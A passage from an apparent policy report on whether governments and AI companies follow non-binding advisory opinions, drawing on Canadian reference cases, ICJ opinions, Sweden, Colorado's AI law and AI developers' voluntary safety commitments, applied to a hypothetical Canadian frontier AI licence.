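The Court also said that it should decline a question if answering would take it outside its proper constitutional role, or if the question was not really a legal one. It left the conduct of any secession talks to politicians. The defence therefore relied on the judges' freedom to refuse questions, whereas the 1912 ruling had relied on the government being free to ignore the answers. Poirier points out that the judges cited the 1912 ruling without mentioning its condition that the opinions must not bind. They also did not mention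 the part of section 53 that requires them to answer every question. Puddister suggests that they may have avoided the old argument because reference opinions had become advisory in name only.

Some time after the Supreme Court of Canada gave its opinion on Quebec's secession, Chief Justice Antonio Lamer told the press that it was only an opinion and that neither Quebec nor the rest of Canada had to follow it. Formally, then, advisory opinions were still not binding. The secession opinion is little evidence that governments follow such opinions, because the duty to negotiate it described would arise only after a clear vote to leave.

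### When defiance pays

A rough calculation shows how these motives combine. Suppose the Supreme Court advises that Parliament has no power to require the licence in the example bill. Ministers can obey and pass a law on safety audits instead, or they can enact the licence anyway. The numbers below are invented, and they measure how much ministers value each result:

- An audit law is worth 30 points.
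- A licence that survives in court is worth 100.
- A licence that a court later strikes down is worth 20 for the time it was in force, but the defeat costs 50 in wasted work and embarrassment.
- Defying the opinion costs 15 in public criticism, whatever happens later.

If p is the chance that a court strikes down the licence, the value of defiance is:

100 × (1 − p) + (20 − 50) × p − 15 = 85 − 130p

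Obeying the opinion is worth 30 to the government, so defying it is better only if p, the chance that the court later rules against the government, is below about 42%. After a recent and unanimous opinion, p might be 90%, and defiance would be worth −32.

| Situation | Chance of losing in court | Value of defying | Value of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent, unanimous opinion | 90% | −32 | 30 |
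| Old or closely divided opinion | 40% | 33 | 30 |
| Slow courts: the licence is worth 80 before it falls, and losing costs 10 | 90% | 58 | 30 |
| No one can sue | 0% | 85 | 30 |
| No one can sue, but criticism costs 80 | 0% | 20 | 30 |

In the slow-courts row, ministers are almost certain to lose but still benefit from defying the opinion, because they get most of what they wanted before the judgment. Two years of licensing might matter a great deal to a government worried about the next few generations of AI models. A court could reduce the incentive to defy the opinion by suspending the licensing requirement until it had heard the case.

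The last two rows resemble the choice Ottawa faced in 1981. No lawsuit could have stopped it, so only heavy political damage could restrain ministers. In this example, the government does better by defying the opinion until the damage from criticism exceeds 70.

Governments have more reason to follow an opinion that points to a lawful alternative. If the judges indicated that a narrower licence would be valid, and ministers valued that licence at 60, defying the opinion would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing was below about 19%. The Court's 2011 opinion on securities regulation and its 2023 opinion on impact assessment both left Ottawa such an alternative.

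The calculation covers only one bill, so it omits the harm that defiance would do to the government's later references. It also assumes that ministers are willing to make such a calculation, which officials with Mathen's "fidelity" would not be.

### When to expect obedience

The Canadian cases suggest that a government is likely to follow an advisory opinion when most of these conditions hold:

1. A court could later hear the same issue in an ordinary case and would probably agree. This is most likely after a recent opinion from a united Supreme Court on a question whose facts change slowly.
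2. That court could act before the government had gained most of what it wanted.
3. The government needs other people to carry out its plan, such as judges to impose fines, provinces to sign an agreement or, in 1981, the British Parliament to pass a law.
4. The answer is clear enough for outsiders to see whether the government has complied.
5. Someone with influence, such as a province or an opposition party, would gain by exposing defiance.
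6. The opinion leaves the government an alternative it can accept.
7. Officials and voters regard the Court as the proper judge of what the constitution means.

The first condition is probably the main reason governments follow opinions in ordinary disputes over federal and provincial powers, where someone can nearly always sue. When nobody can sue, obedience depends on the political conditions, which can change with an election. The seventh condition is the hardest to check in advance, because its effect is visible only when a government has good reason to defy the judges and obeys them anyway.

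## Cases where non-binding opinions were resisted

Some governments outside Canada have openly rejected advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations. The court gives these opinions at the request of the General Assembly or another authorised UN body. It can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented, so a government that dislikes an opinion may never face a binding case on the same issue.

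### Israel's barrier and the Chagos Islands

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier of fences and walls, which it said would keep out suicide bombers. Much of the route ran inside the occupied West Bank, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2004), the judges advised by fourteen votes to one that the parts in occupied territory were illegal and that Israel had to stop building them, dismantle them and pay for the damage. Eleven days later the General Assembly voted 150 to 6 to demand that Israel comply, but Israel kept building.

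Israel argued that the International Court of Justice should not give an advisory opinion on its West Bank barrier, and did not defend the barrier's route. In 2005 Israel's Supreme Court declined to follow the 2004 opinion, partly because the international judges had lacked the security evidence that Israel gave its own judges. But the Israeli court, which could enforce its orders, also ordered the government to reconsider sections of the route that harmed Palestinian villages. The government moved some of them, though it had ignored the international court's unenforceable opinion.

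The opinion was clear and many states publicised Israel's refusal, so two of the conditions for obedience held, but the missing conditions mattered more. No international court could hear the issue again without Israel's consent, Israel needed nobody's help to keep building, and it did not accept the court as the proper judge of its security. In 2024 the court advised that Israel's whole presence in the occupied territory was unlawful, and Israel rejected that opinion too.

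The Chagos opinion at first seemed to fail in the same way. Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It later removed the inhabitants so that the United States could have a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. In *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965* (2019), the judges advised by thirteen to one that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as quickly as possible. The General Assembly gave Britain six months to leave. Britain stayed, and ministers pointed out that the opinion was only advice.

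Mauritius asked for a ruling on its sea boundary with the Maldives, which objected that the case could not proceed while Britain also claimed the Chagos Islands. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the objection. It reasoned that the International Court of Justice's 2019 advisory opinion on the islands had legal effect and that Britain's claim had become a mere assertion. Britain was not a party to the case, but it could now expect other international bodies to take the same view.

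Britain opened negotiations in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025, more than six years after the opinion. Under the treaty, Mauritius gets sovereignty over all the islands, and Britain keeps control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years in return for annual payments. British ministers said that without a deal they expected binding judgments that would threaten the base. Britain had not feared a later case in 2019, but that prospect now influenced its decision, and the lease gave it an acceptable alternative.

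The treaty takes effect only when both countries have ratified it, and Britain needed to pass a law first. By early 2026 the transfer had stalled. President Trump, whose administration had welcomed the deal, attacked it that January as an act of "great stupidity", and the British government postponed a debate on the bill. Britain could not easily carry out its plan over the objections of a country whose cooperation it wanted. Ottawa would have had the same problem in 1981 if the British Parliament had refused to help.

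### Sweden's Council on Legislation

Sweden's Council on Legislation, the panel of serving and former justices that reviews draft laws, meets more resistance than the Supreme Court of Canada does. Swedish governments adopt many of its corrections to wording but sometimes go ahead despite its most serious objections. The share of its recommendations that governments accept would be a poor measure of this resistance, since a government can accept nineteen drafting corrections and reject the one objection that matters.

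The 2026 law on police facial recognition is a recent example. According to the opposition parties, the Council thought the draft went much further than necessary. The law took effect seven months after the government sent the draft for review.

In 2018 the Swedish government proposed letting several thousand young asylum seekers, many of them from Afghanistan, stay in the country to finish secondary school. The Council on Legislation wrote that the bill's drafting had reached the limit of what was acceptable. Parliament passed it anyway. A migration court in Malmö refused to apply the new rules, but a few months later the Migration Court of Appeal held that courts could apply them despite the poor preparation.

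The main condition missing in Sweden is that a court is likely to enforce the advice later. Swedish courts may refuse to apply an unconstitutional law but rarely do, and under the constitution they can apply a law even if the Council was not consulted. Many of the Council's objections concern careless drafting or weak justification, which a later court might criticise without setting the law aside. A Swedish minister with a majority in parliament therefore has much less to fear from ignoring the advice than a Canadian one.

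The members of Sweden's Council on Legislation come from the country's two highest courts, yet ministers don't always follow its opinions, so expertise alone evidently doesn't secure compliance. Canadian ministers might likewise disregard an expert panel's advice on frontier AI bills, even if all its members were retired Supreme Court justices.

### Quebec's secularism law

Canadian legislatures can use the notwithstanding clause to remove the threat of a later defeat in court. Quebec did so preemptively in 2019 when it included the clause in Bill 21, which bars certain public-sector workers from wearing religious symbols at work.

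The Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), decided on 27 November, left Quebec's secularism law largely intact. All seven judges rejected a rule barring members of the provincial legislature from covering their faces while carrying out their duties. The notwithstanding clause could not protect that rule because it does not apply to the Charter's democratic rights. On the rest of the law, a majority rejected the proposed limits on how legislatures may use the clause, including an argument based on the Charter's guarantee of equal rights for men and women.

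The judges also considered whether a court may declare that a law violates Charter rights while the clause keeps it in force. Such a declaration would not change the law, so a teacher barred from wearing a headscarf at work would still be barred. Like a reference opinion, it could influence the government only through how voters, officials and the legislature responded.

Four of the seven judges thought courts have this power, according to *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* (Mach, 2026). In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, Macfarlane (2026) also counted a majority for it and hoped the power would have big implications for provinces that use the notwithstanding clause recklessly.

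Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, is less sure that the Court settled the point. Chief Justice Wagner and Justices Côté and Rowe rejected the power. Justices Kasirer, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin accepted it and would have issued a declaration. Justice Martin would have struck down the law on the ground of sex equality, but wrote that she would otherwise have issued a declaration. So four judges accepted the power, but only three would have used it in this case, and the judgment's summary lists those three as dissenting in part. Hartery thinks only Kasirer had to decide the issue, because the others in favour would have invalidated the legislation on other grounds.

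Quebec therefore received no declaration, so we cannot tell from this case whether one would have led the province to reconsider. Justice Karakatsanis thought declarations could "promote democratic accountability" by informing citizens how their representatives had chosen to override rights. Voters can in principle use that information at an election, because an override lapses unless the legislature renews it. Quebec renewed this override in 2024 and need not do so again until 2029.

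Lawyers who took part in the case are more hopeful about declarations. In *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026), Shalini Konanur of the South Asian Legal Clinic of Ontario predicts that the prospect of a declaration will encourage public interest groups to sue. Eric Freeman of Egale Canada, an LGBTQ rights group, sees value in an impartial judge confirming that a government has unjustifiably violated people's rights, even if nothing else follows. Both represent groups that want to limit use of the clause, and neither cites a legislature that changed a law because of a declaration.

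### Whether words alone have moved a legislature

Quebec's law on commercial signs is the closest Canadian example. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a provincial rule requiring shop signs to be only in French, but suggested that Quebec could require French to be predominant. Within days the province passed a new law that kept outdoor signs in French only and used the notwithstanding clause to protect it.

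Some English-speaking shopkeepers complained about Quebec's sign law to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. In *Ballantyne, Davidson and McIntyre v. Canada* (1993), the committee found that the law violated their freedom of expression. Its findings do not bind Canadian courts or legislatures. A few months later, Quebec passed a new law that allowed other languages on most signs as long as French was predominant, and it did not use the notwithstanding clause.

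The committee deserves only part of the credit. Its findings probably made renewing the override more embarrassing, but the override was due to expire that December, so the government had to decide in 1993 anyway. The Supreme Court had also already described a lawful alternative that the province could accept. Without a similar deadline and alternative, a declaration about Bill 21 would have had to create much more of the pressure for change itself.

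Political pressure can work without a judge's opinion. In November 2022 Ontario used the notwithstanding clause in a law that banned a strike by education workers. Other unions threatened to join the protests, and four days after the law passed, Premier Doug Ford promised to repeal it, before any court had ruled on it. A court's non-binding declaration seems most likely to help when strong opponents can cite it. It would probably achieve little against a law that helps keep the government popular and burdens a minority, as Bill 21 does in Quebec.

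These cases therefore mainly lacked a court that could enforce the right before the government got what it wanted. A government using the clause can protect a law for up to five years at a time and seldom needs other governments to cooperate, so public opinion is the main restraint.

### Alberta's argument that a declaration is an advisory opinion

Alberta has itself used the notwithstanding clause, and it objects that a declaration of this kind is really an advisory opinion. In a written argument to Saskatchewan's appeal court in August 2024, the Attorney General of Alberta reasoned as follows:

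1. A declaration states the actual legal position in a real dispute.
2. While the clause protects a law, the law applies whatever the Charter right would otherwise require. Whether it would have violated that right is therefore a hypothetical question.
3. Courts can answer hypothetical questions only in advisory opinions, and only because a statute allows it.
4. The existing statutes let only federal and provincial cabinets ask for such opinions, so a private person cannot get one.

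To support the third step, Alberta cited the 1910 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the reference power. Two judges had reasoned that they could answer a government's questions as a statutory duty even though this was not ordinary judicial work. Alberta also noted that reference statutes require courts to deliver their opinions in the same way as judgments, which would be unnecessary if the opinions were already judgments. Alberta conceded in a footnote that people often treat advisory opinions as binding.

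In the Bill 21 case, the Attorney General of Alberta argued before the Supreme Court that the notwithstanding clause is part of the constitution, so a law it protects is consistent with the constitution as a whole. Alberta compared a court's declaration about such a law to "a private reference" and said that judges who tried to inform voters would be acting like an interest group at election time. It also argued that the express use of the clause already tells voters that the legislature has overridden certain rights.

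The argument depends on whether the right still exists when a legislature invokes the clause. If the clause lets the legislature decide what the right means for up to five years, as Alberta believes, a judge has nothing left to declare. But if the clause only prevents courts from enforcing the right, a judge can still declare that a law violates it. The wording of section 33 can support either reading. It provides that a protected law "shall have such operation" as it would have without the Charter right, which could refer only to the law's effect or to the right itself.

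A declaration also differs from a reference opinion in ways that Alberta plays down. People affected by the law bring the lawsuit, and a trial judge can hear their evidence and let the government's lawyers test it. This answers much of the usual complaint about abstract review. Alberta's worry that judges would sway voters is also hard to reconcile with its description of the declaration as advice of no practical use.

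An AI developer cannot start a reference. But if Parliament enacted the example bill with the notwithstanding clause, and courts could still issue declarations, it could sue and perhaps obtain a declaration that the licence unjustifiably limited its freedom of expression. The licence would still apply, but ministers would have to defend it in public against a finding they had not requested.

The Supreme Court of Canada may settle the matter in a case about a Saskatchewan law that requires schools to get parents' consent before using a student's preferred pronouns. Saskatchewan's appeal court held in August 2025 that using the notwithstanding clause in advance does not prevent a court from declaring whether a law is consistent with the protected rights, according to Langlois' *UR Pride case* (2026). The province appealed, and the Supreme Court has allowed six attorneys general, including Alberta's,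 and twenty-two other interveners or groups to take part.

Hartery reports that nine judges will hear the appeal over two days in March 2027. Justice Martin left the Court at the end of November 2026, so three of the nine will not have stated a view in the Quebec case. The other six are evenly divided, so each side needs the votes of at least two of the three newcomers for a majority.

If courts keep the power to make such declarations and one declares that Saskatchewan's pronoun law violates students' rights, the province would provide a better test than Quebec has. Saskatchewan passed the law in October 2023, so its override lapses in October 2028 unless the legislature renews it. If the government amended the law or let the override lapse after an adverse declaration, that would be some evidence that the declaration had an effect. Renewing the override without changing the law would suggest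 that it had none, at least when the law's supporters mattered more to the government than its critics.

### Alberta's referendum question

In 2025 an Alberta group wanted to petition for a referendum on whether the province should leave Canada. The province's chief electoral officer asked a judge to review whether the proposed question was lawful. The Court of King's Bench of Alberta (2025) noted that the proceeding was strictly a "special case", though everyone involved called it a reference for convenience. Unlike an ordinary reference, it did not come from the cabinet.

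On 4 December, while Justice Colin Feasby's decision was pending, the Alberta government tabled a bill that would halt the proceeding. The justice minister, Mickey Amery, called it a "reset" and denied that this case was the specific reason, according to CJME. The organisers could apply again at no cost. The Calgary Journal reported that the bill also removed the requirement for election officials to consider whether a proposed question was constitutional.

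Justice Feasby ruled the next day that the proposal violated the constitution (Global News, 2025). The judge also called the bill undemocratic (Lethbridge News Now, *Judge calls Alberta bill on referendum drives undemocratic*, 2025). The bill became law on 11 December (Government of Alberta, *Improving democratic processes and access to justice*, 2025).

Alberta's government resisted the court's involvement, but it had not asked for an advisory opinion and then defied it. Justice Feasby was applying a test in a provincial statute, which the legislature was entitled to change. The new law did not contradict the Supreme Court's 1998 opinion on secession, because it did not assert that Alberta could leave Canada on its own. Still, the government acted before the decision came out and made it largely irrelevant to the organisers, who no longer had to pass the test that their question had failed.

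Two of the conditions for obedience were missing, because the government could change the rule before the decision had any practical effect and did not accept that a judge should decide the matter. Premier Danielle Smith said on the radio that people seeking a referendum should not face "gatekeepers" such as the courts (Lethbridge News Now, 2025). Only a year earlier, her government had referred the amended Impact Assessment Act to Alberta's appeal court, so it evidently valued judges' opinions when it chose the question and expected a favourable answer.

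An AI law that depended on a similar procedure would have the same weakness. If the example bill required the cabinet to go back to the Supreme Court whenever an assumption behind the Court's first opinion stopped being true, a majority in a later Parliament could repeal that duty before the judges answered.

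## Whether lawmakers, regulators and AI companies would follow an opinion on AI rules

If the Supreme Court of Canada gave an opinion on the example bill, lawmakers would have to decide whether to pass the bill, and the regulator would have to decide whether to enforce it. Lower courts, AI developers and foreign governments would also react, but for different reasons. A developer has to obey the law, not the opinion, so it would use the opinion mainly to predict how judges will rule later.

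Canadian courts have never given an opinion on a frontier AI rule, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The most useful evidence about lawmakers and regulators comes from Colorado, which replaced an AI law while a lawsuit against it was pending. Several studies have examined AI developers' voluntary promises.

### Lawmakers in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It was not a frontier AI rule, because it applied based on how a company used a system, not how capable the model was. But the state later had to choose between defending a doubtful law and changing it, as a Canadian cabinet would after an unfavourable opinion.

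Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court on April 9, 2026. The US Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

On April 24 the defendant, Colorado attorney general Philip Weiser, and the plaintiffs jointly asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law, according to StateScoop. The law firm Proskauer reports that Weiser also said he did not intend to make rules under the existing law. A magistrate judge granted the pause on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred Weiser from investigating or punishing any violation that occurred up to fourteen days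 after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The law had been due to take effect on June 30, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) noted. No judge had considered whether the law was constitutional.

Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that the new law dropped mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. It focuses on telling people when a system has influenced a decision against them and letting them ask for human review.

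Colorado's legislature already wanted a narrower AI law before xAI sued, though the lawsuit probably added urgency. Legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Polis had signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The governor's working group had produced a substitute before the lawsuit.

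An unfavourable opinion on an AI licence would probably work in a similar way. A legislature with doubts about the licence could use the opinion as a reason to drop it, while one that strongly wanted a licence would look for a version the judges might accept.

Colorado could have asked its Supreme Court about the bill before passing it, because the court is one of the few US state courts that answer questions from the governor or the legislature. The justices could have advised on the equal protection problem in 2024, although their opinion would not have bound federal courts. Instead, companies spent two years preparing for a law that never took effect.

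### Regulators

A regulator can respond to an opinion faster than a legislature can, by declining to enforce the doubtful parts of a law. Weiser did this before any ruling, and Canada's environment minister issued interim guidance thirteen days after the Supreme Court's 2023 opinion on impact assessment. But a regulator can also reverse that decision, so companies may not be able to rely on it.

Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Attorney General Weiser's office published draft rules in August and took comments until October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. When businesses asked for more time, the office replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology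 Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement did not define those violations and would not bind future enforcement decisions. The Chamber wanted at least a year's delay, so it had reason to stress the uncertainty. Its point is still sound, especially since Colorado elected a new attorney general in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, and Griswold may not share Weiser's priorities.

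Two other limits on enforcement are firmer. First, until 2030, the new law requires the attorney general to give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. Second, the April court order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. It bars the state from acting on violations of the new law until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI can file up to 28 days after the final rules.

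A Canadian minister who wants developers to trust a pause in AI licensing after an unfavourable opinion should put the pause in a regulation with an end date. A favourable opinion might lead the regulator to mistake approval of its powers for approval of each decision it makes.

### Lower courts and foreign governments

Lower courts would probably follow the opinion most reliably, since Canadian judges already treat reference opinions as precedent. Their response matters because they would hear prosecutions of unlicensed developers and challenges to the regulator's decisions. They could rarely depart from the opinion unless new evidence reopened the question of justification.

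Most frontier developers are based outside Canada. Their home governments would have no reason to obey a Canadian opinion and could make compliance harder. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that such companies risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement. Sequeira (2026) reported that month in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed.

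A licence that required safeguards against AI help with weapons would be less open to this complaint than a rule about bias. But Ottawa and Washington could still give an American developer contradictory instructions, and the Supreme Court of Canada could rule only on the Canadian ones. The court's reasoning might have more influence abroad than its conclusion. For example, if it explained whether model weights count as expression, foreign courts and drafters could use the analysis without accepting Canadian law.

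### How AI companies treat their own promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangers and protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

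The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

These scores could understate what companies did, because the researchers counted only what companies had published, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. The scores could also overstate the effect of the commitments, because the researchers could not tell how the companies would have behaved without them. For example, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

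Companies also write safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test and control their most capable models. At least twelve had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The study did not assess whether companies kept their promises. Many of the promises contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken them.

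Outsiders have still accused AI companies of breaking their own safety policies. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew) reported that xAI released a model in violation of a policy it had just published. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although the company writes the framework itself.

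A company can also change its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared individual commitments across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and illustrated it with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its definitions as sharper.

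The 75% figure leaves out new commitments. Companies added 173 commitments and strengthened 77 existing ones, while they weakened, removed or moved 230, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. Zhu's stronger finding is that for 64% of significant changes, a reader could not tell from the company's own account exactly what had changed. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. Claude models did much of the coding and Zhu resolved the disputes, with no second human coder, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the findings.

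### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

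Companies had practical reasons to sign the code. When the European Commission invited signatures, it promised that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the code, which would make enforcement more predictable and reduce their paperwork. Bertuzzi added that signatories could expect smaller fines. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and prove it another way.

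There is little evidence yet on whether signatories follow the code. The EU began enforcing its rules for these models only in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. If signatories follow the code closely over the next few years, this enforcement will probably be a large part of the reason.

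### How far this evidence applies to a court's opinion

AI companies' mixed record of keeping promises is weak evidence that governments would ignore a court's opinion, or that developers would ignore a law that judges had approved. A company can revise its own promises when conditions change, but neither a developer nor the government can rewrite a court's reading of the law.

The EU code is closer to a reference opinion than the White House commitments are. Neither the code nor an opinion is formally binding, but people can learn from either how an authority with real power is likely to treat them. Many companies signed the code, which suggests that they value knowing this in advance. Meta's refusal to sign shows that a company may reject the authority's likely view and argue for its own reading of the law.

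The evidence on promises applies more directly when there is no binding law yet. If Ottawa asked developers to accept voluntary testing while the Court considered the example bill, companies would probably share what they already publish and do less on costly or secret matters such as protecting model weights. Ministers should keep a dated copy of each promise and require companies to list every change to it.

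### What a favourable opinion would do

A favourable opinion would make lawsuits against the licence less likely to succeed, but large developers might still sue. Suppose the licence delays a model's release by two months, which costs a large developer $200 million, and a lawsuit costs $5 million. The developer gains from suing if its chance of winning is above:

5 ÷ 200 = 2.5%

An opinion might reduce a large developer's chance of winning from 40% to 5%, and suing would still be worthwhile. A smaller developer that would lose only $20 million from the delay would need at least a 25% chance of winning to break even, so the same opinion would deter it. If suing also cost each company $10 million in damaged relations with the regulator and the public, the large developer's break-even chance would rise to 7.5%, and it would not sue either. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an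 opinion deters the companies with the least at stake, and the licence is not mainly meant for them.

The opinion would still help the regulator if a developer sued anyway. Canadian courts seldom suspend a law before trial, because they presume that it serves the public, and a recent opinion in the law's favour would make suspension even less likely. The developer would have to comply while the case continued.

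An opinion would somewhat reassure investors, because a court would be less likely to strike down the whole scheme after companies had paid to comply. But companies also want to know when the rules start, which tests they must pass and what counts as a serious violation, as the Chamber's comments in Colorado show. An opinion on Parliament's powers would not cover those details.

If the judges based their reasons on evidence, future challengers would also know what they had to disprove. If the judges upheld the licence because auditors could not reliably detect a particular danger, developers would have a strong incentive to improve audits and then return to court. This would be a good outcome if the audits worked. The government could prepare by reviewing the licence regularly, so that it learned of better methods before it had to defend the old ones.

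### What an unfavourable opinion could destroy

Wrongly advising against a bill is a harder mistake to correct than wrongly upholding a law. People subject to a law can return to court with better evidence, as the sex workers did in *Bedford*. But if judges advise against a bill, the government will probably drop it. Then nobody can be charged under it, no lower court hears a case, and no evidence accumulates about how it would have worked. The mistake could last until a later government wanted to try again.

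Colorado repealed the risk-management programmes and impact assessments in its 2024 law before anyone could find out whether they were a good idea or a waste of money. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the law as never implemented.

The danger of misreading an opinion is greatest when it rests on a lack of proof. Judges might accept that an AI licence could be justified but advise that the federal government had not shown that audits would be inadequate. Opponents would say that the Court had rejected licensing, although the judges had only found the evidence insufficient. A cabinet that still wanted the rule could collect better evidence under a reporting law and refer the bill again.

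An unfavourable answer on Parliament's authority is less likely to result from a mistake about the evidence. It also does less lasting damage to the policy, because the provinces then know that they may act.

### Canada, the United States and an international agreement

The conditions that make governments follow advisory opinions are met far more fully in some of these three settings than in others. The US column covers a hypothetical case in which a state's top court has advised on a state frontier AI bill, and the last column covers one in which the International Court of Justice has advised on a treaty limiting dangerous AI development.

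| Condition | Canada | A US state | International AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later court would probably agree | Yes, most clearly on the division of powers | State courts yes, federal courts perhaps not | Only if the treaty gives a court power to decide disputes |
| It could act before the government got what it wanted | Doubtful for short-lived rules | Often, through an early lawsuit | Unlikely |
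| The government needs others to carry out its plan | Yes, judges to impose fines and sometimes provinces | Yes, judges to impose fines | Often not, if the state controls its own developers |
| Outsiders can see whether it complied | Yes, from the statute | Yes, from the statute | Hard, because training can be secret |
| Someone would expose defiance | Provinces, opposition parties and developers | Companies and the federal government | Rival states, if they could detect it |
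| It has an acceptable alternative | Audits or a narrower licence | Audits and disclosure | Perhaps none, if it thinks rivals are cheating |
| It accepts the court as the proper judge | Generally yes | Yes for state law, less so for federal rights | Doubtful for major powers on security |

An opinion is most likely to be followed in Canada. I expect a federal cabinet would drop or redraft the licence after a clear Supreme Court opinion that Parliament lacked the power to pass it.

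 The main exceptions are a short-lived rule that courts would reach too late and a Charter defect that the notwithstanding clause could cover.

In the United States, a state legislature would probably follow its own top court, but the opinion would settle less. A developer could still challenge the law in federal court under the First Amendment, and the federal government could join the challenge, as it did in Colorado. The Colorado case also suggests that a state facing both a wealthy company and the Justice Department may back down before any court rules. An opinion in the law's favour might give state officials more confidence to defend it.

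Drafters would have to do the most to secure compliance in an international agreement. Governments have defied the International Court of Justice on security questions, and many would see AI as a security question. The drafters could have members agree in advance to accept the court's opinions as decisive, as states did in the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations for disputes between the UN and a member. A state could still refuse to comply, but it could no longer dismiss the opinion as only advice.

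That clause would be of little use without inspections. The judges could explain what the treaty prohibited, but other members would also need to know whether a state was secretly training a prohibited model. The agreement could let inspectors establish the facts, then send only the disputed legal point to the court. Members would also have to pass domestic laws, because such a treaty binds states, not the companies that build the models.
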